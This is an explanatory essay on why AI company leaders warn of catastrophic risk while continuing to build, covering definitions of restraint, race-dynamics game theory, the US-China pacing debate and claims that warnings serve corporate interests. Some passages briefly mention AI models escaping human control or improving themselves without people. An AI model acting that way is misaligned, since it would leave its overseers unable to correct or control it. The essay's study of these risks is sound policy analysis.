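# Why builders of dangerous technology warn of the danger and keep building, and what this does to safety norms

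## What counts as a warning and what counts as restraint

People who build a dangerous technology are often among the first to warn the public about it, and most of them go on building. Physicists did this with nuclear weapons and biologists with genetic engineering, and the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies do it now. People disagree about whether such warnings make anyone build more carefully or more slowly, partly because they use the same few words for different things.

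The best-known recent warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Kevin Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the research behind modern AI. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed. Roose noted that many of the industry leaders who shared these fears were "furiously racing" to build the technology faster than their competitors.

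OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also builds large AI models, but its leaders had not signed the extinction statement when the Center for AI Safety issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included the chief technology officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's main early backer, and two co-founders of xAI, the company Elon Musk started in 2023.

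Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the sentence was kept short because a long menu of proposed measures would have diluted the message, and the aim was to unite people who disagreed about remedies. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed a different letter, which asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few of them worked at the leading laboratories. So the people running those laboratories signed the statement that committed them to nothing, and mostly did not sign the letter that asked them to pause. They may have had good reasons, such as thinking a pause unworkable, but signing a warning is a different kind of act from calling for a pause.

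### Builders, warnings, restraint and norms

A *builder* is a person or organisation that does leading work on a technology and has some power over how fast it advances. Altman and OpenAI are both builders. Many of the signers were not, including a US congressman and a professor of climate science. Hinton is a borderline case because he presumably lost most of his power over the pace of the work when he left Google that same month. He said he left to speak more freely about the harms.

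A *warning* is a public statement by a builder that the technology it is building could cause very great harm. The campaign group ControlAI keeps a list of such statements. In one from October 2023, Amodei puts the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. Private worry does not count. Hendrycks described the 2023 statement as a "coming-out" for leaders who had until then kept their concerns to themselves.

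*Restraint* means giving up or delaying, because of the danger, something the builder could have done and wanted to do. A company shows restraint if it has a finished model and waiting customers but holds the model back for three months because testers found that it could help someone make a pathogen. Scrapping the model because it works badly is an ordinary business decision, even if the company cites safety in its press release.

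Other writers define restraint more narrowly. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), reserves the word for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, which would leave out every delay, including the pause that the first 2023 letter requested. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone passed up substantial value because of "concerns about downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor". That test suits harms like pollution, which fall on the neighbours, but it fits extinction poorly because the builder would die too. A decision counts as restraint if fear of the danger motivated it, whoever stood to suffer.

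A *safety norm* is a shared expectation about what careful builders do, which others enforce by noticing and punishing breaches. If every AI company expects the others to test, before release, whether a new model can help with biological weapons, and if rivals, customers and journalists punish a company that skips the test, there is a safety norm, with or without a law. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents it, people conform to a norm when they believe that others will conform and that others think they should conform too. The encyclopedia contrasts this with brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everybody would keep doing whatever the neighbours did. Similarly, if several companies run the same test because each finds it useful, they share a habit, and nobody punishes a company that drops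 the test.

The organisers of the 2023 statement wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Hendrycks thought AI researchers each wrongly supposed that only a handful of colleagues were worried. Psychologists have long known of groups whose members misjudge one another like this. In one study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. David Krueger, the machine learning professor who initiated the statement, later told Canadian members of parliament that human extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. If he is right, the signers helped to break a norm of silence, but they did not set a norm for how companies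 should act. The statement describes no conduct, so nobody could use it to show that a particular company had fallen short.

### Six steps, from words to binding rules

What builders do about a danger ranges from the very cheap to the very costly, and a rough scale helps in comparing cases.

| Step | What the builder does | What it might look like at an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Words only | States that the danger exists | The chief executive signs an open letter |
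| 2. Conditional promise | Undertakes to act if something happens | "If a model can do X, we will not release it without safeguard Y" |
| 3. Procedures | Sets up testing, security or outside audit | An outside assessor examines a model before release |
| 4. Delay | Holds back for a time something it could do now | A finished model stays unreleased for three months |
| 5. Halt | Gives up a line of work, with no date for resuming | The company closes a research programme that was succeeding |
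| 6. Binding rule | Comes under a rule that somebody else can enforce | A regulator can refuse a licence or impose fines |

A call for a measure counts as words until the measure exists. In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for government regulation, and he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both belong at step 1 because they were only requests for step 6.

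Even at the top of the scale, a law that obliges companies to publish a safety report need not slow them any more than a voluntary report would. Step 6 identifies who can enforce a measure, but how much the builder gives up depends on what the rule requires. A rule that enforces a delay or a halt restrains the builder much more than one that enforces paperwork.

A builder can take all of the first three steps and keep going at full speed. This is obvious for words. A conditional promise requires nothing of the builder until its condition is met, and perhaps nothing then. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) presents such promises as an option for companies and governments that want to prepare for catastrophic risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology". In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR,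 an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published policies of a dozen companies. METR identified capability thresholds, security for the model's files, limits on how people can use a released model, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The halting conditions apply only if a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards do, so a company whose safeguards are ready in time keeps its promise without ever stopping.

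This makes conditional promises hard to classify when they are published. If the condition is met before the safeguards are ready and the company stops, the promise becomes a delay or a halt. If the company rewrites the promise instead, it was only words.

Safety procedures take money and skilled people's time. But testers can examine one model while engineers train the next, and an audit slows the work only if someone has the power to delay a release over a bad result and uses it. A long list of procedures is therefore poor evidence that a company is willing to stop. Companies still need to test, because a company that never tests has no way of knowing when it should stop.

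### Sincerity, justification and effect

Arguments about a company that warns of a technology's dangers and keeps building it tend to mix up three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the company means the warning, whether it is right to continue, and what effects the warning has.

The date of a warning can help show whether it was sincere. According to ControlAI, Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI did not yet exist, so he can hardly have invented the fear to sell its products, though his beliefs may have changed since. His later work on building the technology does not settle whether he was sincere, because a person can believe that a technology is dangerous and also that someone else will build it anyway.

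Whether that second belief is true, and whether it is a good enough reason, are questions of justification. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that Americans usually argue for pressing on by saying that China will build superintelligent AI if the United States does not, and that this claim is false. His reason was that very few suppliers make advanced AI chips, which gives governments a practical way to stop everyone. One can accept all of that and still think the company heads are honest but mistaken.

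A warning's effects depend on what other people do with it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited the statement in her annual address when she called for a global panel on AI like the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). She could have done that whatever Altman privately thought. In TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement*, Chirag Shah of the University of Washington objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias and discrimination in systems already in use, and compared it to building fallout shelters while people go hungry. His objection would apply even if every signer had been sincere. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell defended the statement as a reasonable precaution against a risk nobody yet understands. Krueger, who has more reason than most to think well of the statement, told the parliamentarians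 that the world was still not taking the steps it needed to. The September 2026 calls to slow down raise all three questions again.

### Why past cases can mislead

The past warnings that people remember are a bad sample for studying what warnings lead to.

In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested a claim about economic growth in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown rich so fast kept studying the same five: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept their trade unions weak, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, countries with more repression did grow faster. Across the developing world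 as a whole, the relationship disappeared (the slope was slightly negative, and repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth). Many slow-growing countries that the scholars had not studied had repressed their unions just as hard.

To learn whether warnings go with restraint, one would need to compare builders who warned with builders who did not, and see who in each group stopped and who carried on. The famous stories come mostly from builders who warned and carried on, because those make good stories and because the technology then exists for people to write about. Maas points out that weapons that were built are well remembered, while those that were proposed but never built get little attention. He has collected a fair number of the unbuilt ones, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times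 as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks even this list is probably an undercount, since some ideas died without leaving any public record. Careful sampling of the surviving records cannot recover those ideas.

Restraint may be much more common than it looks, but the little evidence on quiet abandonment suggests that much of it has nothing to do with danger. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In only 91 of them, under 5 per cent, had the organisation abandoned the system. Ethical concerns had played a part in 81 of the 91, and in 77 the system was already in use when it was abandoned. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI systems and found 12 more cases, many from before release. Most of these systems were abandoned because of technical trouble, a shortage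 of money or skills, or changes in what the organisation wanted. Twelve cases are too few to support an estimate, and most involved ordinary business tools. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if public records mostly cover abandonments that follow a scandal. Such records would make abandonment look rarer than it is, and more often motivated by ethical concerns.

Decisions to drop or change research can be hard to see from outside, as a study from medicine shows. In 2003 members of the US Congress attacked a set of government research grants, most of them for work on sexual behaviour and drug use. None of the researchers lost their funding. But when Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed 82 of them, 17 per cent had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and another 7 per cent had changed their work to make it less contentious. About half had removed provocative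 words from their grant applications, usually while continuing the same research. A search of public records would have found very little of this. The researchers were afraid of political trouble, so their changes would not count as restraint. Organised halts in response to danger, such as the 1970s moratorium on some genetic engineering, are rare by comparison.

When work stops after a builder's warning, it can be a mistake to credit the warning. Maas attributes the end of the nuclear-powered aircraft to both safety worries and heavy costs. Teller's giant bomb might have failed to find a buyer because it was monstrous or because it was useless, and we can't tell which from the outcome. Maas is more worried about the opposite error, in which people assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked and so overlook a real decision to hold back. He finds a few cases in which concern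 about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been decisive.

An AI company that postpones a release on safety grounds may also lack the computing power to serve its customers, but outsiders will hear about the safety grounds. They can check whether the builder had the means to go ahead and somebody willing to pay, and whether work resumed once costs fell, even though the danger hadn't changed. The most useful comparison is with rivals. If they faced the same costs and stopped without hearing a warning, the warning probably did little.

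## The race argument: someone less careful would build it

Builders who warn of a technology but keep building it often say that someone less careful would build it anyway. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Jack Clark (2025), who co-founded Anthropic with him, told a US House committee that AI from authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders might prefer.

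An Anthropic founder builds partly to keep the lead from China, and people in China reason in much the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. But if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, he wrote, "other companies' models would develop all the same" and would end his career anyway. He also builds partly because he wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it.

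The argument combines three claims: the technology is coming whether or not any one builder takes part, a careful builder at the front lowers the total risk, and a builder that stops alone hands the lead to others. It requires only that one builder's withdrawal would not stop the rest, so a person can accept it without believing that nothing can stop a technology.

### Amodei's race to the top

The claim that a careful builder lowers the total risk needs the most defending, because the builder also adds a competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from the idea that the size of the danger depends on what developers do. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether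 they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

A company can also affect how other companies build their models, which Amodei calls the *race to the top*. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract good researchers, so rivals have a reason to match those practices. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. The aim is for the overall risk to be lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. People often take the phrase to mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but Amodei says it does not mean that.

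Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they "chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

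This is plausible, since companies competing for scarce researchers presumably want to know why they lose them. But the only person who reports it is the chief executive whose strategy it supports, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that the reasons candidates give are unreliable. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite X because Anthropic values X, which gives the company they turned down a false impression of how much X matters to recruits.

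Recruiting pressure also seems likely to spread safety procedures much more easily than restraint. Copying a test or a published risk report takes a little money and staff time, but a rival that copies a three-month delay may lose its place at the front.

Amodei concedes a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

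Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this concession does more damage than Amodei allows. He argues that if Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, it induces its rivals to race towards both. That would be worthwhile if the safety standard at the "top" were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but he considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the race speeds up development without making it safe enough. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote that the race to the top still works from there, though less powerfully.

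The footnote distinguishes having a careful company in the industry from having that company in the lead. The recruiting story supports having one in the industry. It would justify leading only if the extra pull from being in front outweighed the extra acceleration, and Amodei doesn't estimate either.

### What competition does to care

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how competition might reduce safety even among teams that all wanted to avoid a disaster. In their model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise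 causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

Teams may also care who wins. If a rival succeeds, a losing team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *µ* determines how much skill matters. A team gains little by skimping on precautions when *µ* is high, but a reckless team can overtake a more skilful one when *µ* is low.

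Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The calculation is shortest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this case was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose every team has the same safety level, and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The reduction does harm only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that value is 1 or more.

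This shows why extra teams are dangerous. The more rivals a team has, the less likely it is that its own AI will be the one that gets built, so the less its own carelessness costs it. The gain from trimming stays the same. Setting *µ* at 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
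| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Knowing about rivals makes the outcome worse in every row of the table. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its margin over the runner-up. A leader with a large margin can take full precautions, but one with a small margin has to cut safety until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. If the two are almost equal, the leader cuts nearly all of its precautions. Teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same moderate level of safety, so a close rival never pushes them to cut that far. Adding teams makes a small margin more likely.

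The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make the outcome safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

AI companies today release their models and publish test scores, so they know far more about one another than the model's ignorant teams do. A new company adds a competitor and probably narrows the gap at the top, both of which increase the risk of disaster in the model. But the model cannot represent the race to the top, because all its teams care equally about disaster and none of them learns safety techniques from another. It therefore gives a reason to expect that a careful company adds some risk by joining, but leaves open whether the company's example offsets that risk.

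Besides trying to win, teams could reduce the danger by all pledging to give away a share of any enormous profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added such a pledge to the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less. If the teams value the good causes as highly as their own profits, a pledge of half the prize halves the effective enmity. For two well-informed teams that start at *e* = 1, this cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. The pledge can take effect only once every competitor has signed, so no team has to commit before the others. Bova and colleagues found that the pledge helps companies most when the competition is most dangerous, though they note that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

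### When racing pays

An invented example with two companies shows what a builder must believe for racing to be worthwhile. Each company can be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 to a company, a win by its rival is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth −*L*. If both are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If only one is fast, the risk is 15 per cent, and the fast company wins 80 per cent of the time when there is no catastrophe. If both are fast, the risk is 25 per cent. When both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win.

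If both are careful, for instance, a company has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and then gets 100 or 20 with equal odds, an average of 60. Its expected payoff is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05*L*, or 57 − 0.05*L*. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

| The company's own choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 57 − 0.05*L* | 30.6 − 0.15*L* |
| Fast | 71.4 − 0.15*L* | 45 − 0.25*L* |

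Whether its rival is careful or fast, a company that goes fast gains 14.4 and adds ten percentage points of risk, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.1*L*. Going fast is therefore the better choice as long as *L* is below 144. If *L* is 100, both companies race and each expects 20, although each could have expected 52 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If *L* is 200, there is no dilemma, because being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

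On this scale, a loss of 144 is less than one and a half times as bad as winning is good, and most people would consider human extinction far worse than that. Two companies that really believed extinction was that bad would each gain by slowing down alone, so they would not need a treaty.

Now suppose each company thinks a rival's win would be a calamity in its own right, valued at minus 50. Going fast then gains 35.75 and still loses 0.1*L*, so the threshold rises to 357.5. With *L* at 200, companies that would have been careful now race, though the technology is exactly as dangerous as before. Both thresholds correspond to the same level of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, with racing becoming worthwhile once a rival's win is about a third as bad as a catastrophe.

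The choice to race also depends on how dangerous builders believe racing is. If each fast company adds five points of risk instead of ten, and the other values are the original ones, racing is the better choice as long as *L* is below 372. Builders who think going fast adds little risk will therefore race at stakes that would stop more worried ones.

The phrase "someone would build it anyway" best fits another variation. Suppose one fast company still brings the risk to 15 per cent, but a second raises it only to 18 because the first has already added most of the risk. The threshold is still 144 against a careful rival but rises to 620 against a fast one. For any loss between those figures, each company wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so both would be careful if they trusted each other and both would race if they did not. If the second fast company added no risk, *L* would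 cancel out, and a company facing a fast rival would do better to race however large the loss.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result with a more elaborate model. Its players face a shared disaster, but they lose so much by coming second that they deploy as if there were no danger, however large it is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that a country serves its own interest by racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most of what people can do). It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people overestimate what the winner would gain. In the two-company example, each company chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Real companies and governments watch each other for years, so a builder that races because it expects a reckless rival may help make its rival reckless.

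Competition alone, then, does not explain why builders race. A chief executive who says AI could kill everyone but races anyway may believe that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad, that speed adds little danger, or that the rival will race regardless. Any of these could be true, but each needs evidence. Builders have been wrong about a rival before, as when physicists raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was nowhere near building one.

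### How far the United States could slow down

For American companies, the rival in this argument is usually China. In his September essay, Amodei proposed *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting it. But he argued that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because beyond that point those projects could pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the Chinese projects would run the risks American companies are trying to prevent and, if they survived, could "militarily dominate democracies".

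Some powerful Americans reject any slowdown in AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote a month before Amodei's essay that delaying American models "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk.

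David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, made a different objection from this camp's, though he can sound like part of it. Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But he opposed what they wanted from the government in return, which was to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to set up an approval process that would displace ordinary product liability.

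Sacks's challenge is fair to anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than a rival's win. In the two-company example, such a builder gains by slowing down alone, so it needs no waiver. The challenge is less fair to a builder in a prisoner's dilemma, who would lose by slowing down first but gain from an agreement that bound both sides. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, so he evidently thinks at least part of the problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

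In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates the American lead in research and development at a few months. Amodei writes in his September essay that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. By his own rule, then, he wants more time than the United States has. He proposes to extend the lead with tighter controls on chip exports, more effort against smuggling and better security for the models.

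Lifland (2026), who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a year or two of slowdown would not be enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to imply that a slowdown at home could probably achieve this. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland adds that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so an international agreement is likely to be necessary.

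Lifland's group estimates that some of the proposed measures would delay the full automation of AI research only briefly. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without people. The group estimates that this waiting period would delay full automation by about two months, and that Anthropic's own six-week postponement of a training run delays it by two or three days.

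Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If two years of work would solve most of it, a lengthened lead might just give Amodei's plan enough time. If it would take ten, no plausible lead is long enough, and a company that means to stay ahead of China is choosing to build AI before it knows how to do so safely.

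Parrack assumes pacing is good for safety and asks whether the United States can do it while competing with China. He thinks it can, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power. As AI systems do more of the research, the speed of that research depends increasingly on computing power. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead for safety and still set its own pace against China afterwards. Sprinting is also slower than it looks, since OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

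If Parrack is right, Amodei's rule is too strict, because it treats the lead as a fixed number of months that the country can use only once. The obvious weakness in his argument is theft. Parrack accepts that China could wipe out much of the lead overnight by stealing a model or training its own models on the outputs of American ones, and he says the companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state.

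Anthropic argued in a 2026 policy paper that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Yet Chinese models remain close to the best American ones, which Anthropic attributes partly to Chinese companies smuggling chips and renting American computing power through data centres abroad.

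To the extent that Chinese laboratories keep up by learning from American models, however, they would have less to learn from if American laboratories slowed down. Copying can help them close the gap, but taking the lead would require a different sort of work. The race argument is stronger if Chinese companies could advance just as fast on their own, and the people who stress how much China copies seldom say whether they think this is possible.

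Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots, factories and drones. A lead is dangerous when it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through cyberattacks. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that the same systems will obey the state that built them. A commanding American lead might also provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI work, if it thought American companies were about to build AGI.

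The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay gives some support to that worry. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that the state-backed Global Times had dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Two days later the same newspaper ran Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts argued that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse both aim to contain China. The newspaper has its own reasons to say this, but Amodei does pair the slowdown with tighter export controls, so a reader in Beijing could reasonably suspect that it is meant to preserve an American advantage. If Lifland is right that only an international deal can make the risk small, that suspicion is a serious problem for the plan.

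### What would settle the argument

Much of this dispute depends on things that people could measure. One is the American lead, meaning the number of months between an American model first showing a particular dangerous ability and a Chinese model matching it. A general ranking of models would not be enough, for the reasons Bauschard gives. An even more useful measurement would be how Chinese progress responds when American progress slows. If Chinese laboratories kept their pace, that would support Amodei's limit, but if they slowed too, the United States could wait longer than its lead suggests.

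The other is whether rivals copy safeguards faster than they copy capabilities. Amodei's September essay offers an early test. He promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. According to The Patriot Post, Altman agreed within days that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk and Hassabis followed. Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, so this spread much faster than capabilities do, but the rivals had only copied a promise. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and the comparison with its rivals should start from the day each company gives evaluators real access.

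The comparison also has to include China. American companies compete with Anthropic for the same researchers and customers, so the recruiting mechanism can influence them, but it presumably has much less influence on Chinese companies. If Chinese laboratories adopt new capabilities within months but adopt safeguards late or never, a careful American company in the lead could make its American rivals safer while speeding up the competitors it says it fears most.

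Even rapid copying would not show that Anthropic had caused it, since a frightening incident or a new law can lead every company to adopt the same practice. Practices that Anthropic does not follow would make a useful control group. If they spread just as quickly, something other than Anthropic's example is influencing the industry, and that influence would probably continue if Anthropic were in second place.

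## The interest argument: warnings bring trust, money and influence

The race argument explains why a worried builder might keep building, but not why it would publicize its worry. Cigarette companies didn't publicize theirs. In December 1953, as scientific evidence against smoking was building up, the heads of several American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more research. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies defend themselves very differently, by constantly talking about future dangers.

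In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both called their most advanced models dangerous and asked for regulation and independent testing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 27 September 2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press (AP) asked what their companies stood to gain. She pointed to the November midterm elections and to the money the companies and their investors hoped to make from stock market listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to be trying to win over the public and set the terms of their own safety rules.

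An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, speaking for OpenAI, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply shows that it did not invent the concern for the elections, but a company could easily spend years asking for rules that would suit it. OpenAI's reply is better because pausing means giving something up, though how much depends on what the company would otherwise have done.

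People who say that warnings benefit whoever gives them may mean that warnings advertise the product, win trust, shape the rules in the company's favour, or draw attention away from harms happening now. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Advertising, trust, rules and distraction

In 2021 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined *criti-hype* for criticism that depends on the hype around a technology and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to software that its makers say can read people's emotions. Campaigners who want to ban the software in a few settings because they consider it so powerful end up supporting the makers' claim that it works.

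Builders have more to gain from warnings than campaigners do, since a machine powerful enough to end the world would presumably be useful for ordinary work too. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compares the signers of the 2023 extinction statement to people shouting "hold me back!" The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls such warnings "doom trolling". He wants AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer businesses, which would include affirming that they don't intend to cause existential damage. But hardly anybody accuses them of intending it, and good intentions don't rule out accidents, so his advice is sound only if the danger is already small.

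Showing that the advertising works would require finding customers or investors who paid more because of a warning. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists encouraging investment among the ways that talk of existential risk helps companies, because such talk supports the belief that AI will be extremely powerful. That is plausible, but investors have also watched the models improve, which would have attracted them even without the warnings.

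The evidence on trust is a little better. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) reviewed research on how organisations come to seem acceptable and identified three main forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on an audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on the organisation being easy to understand or so familiar that people take it for granted. A warning could bring an AI company all three. A bank may prefer a cautious supplier because mistakes are expensive, an engineer may feel better about working for the company, and officials may get into the habit of asking it what the safety rules should be.

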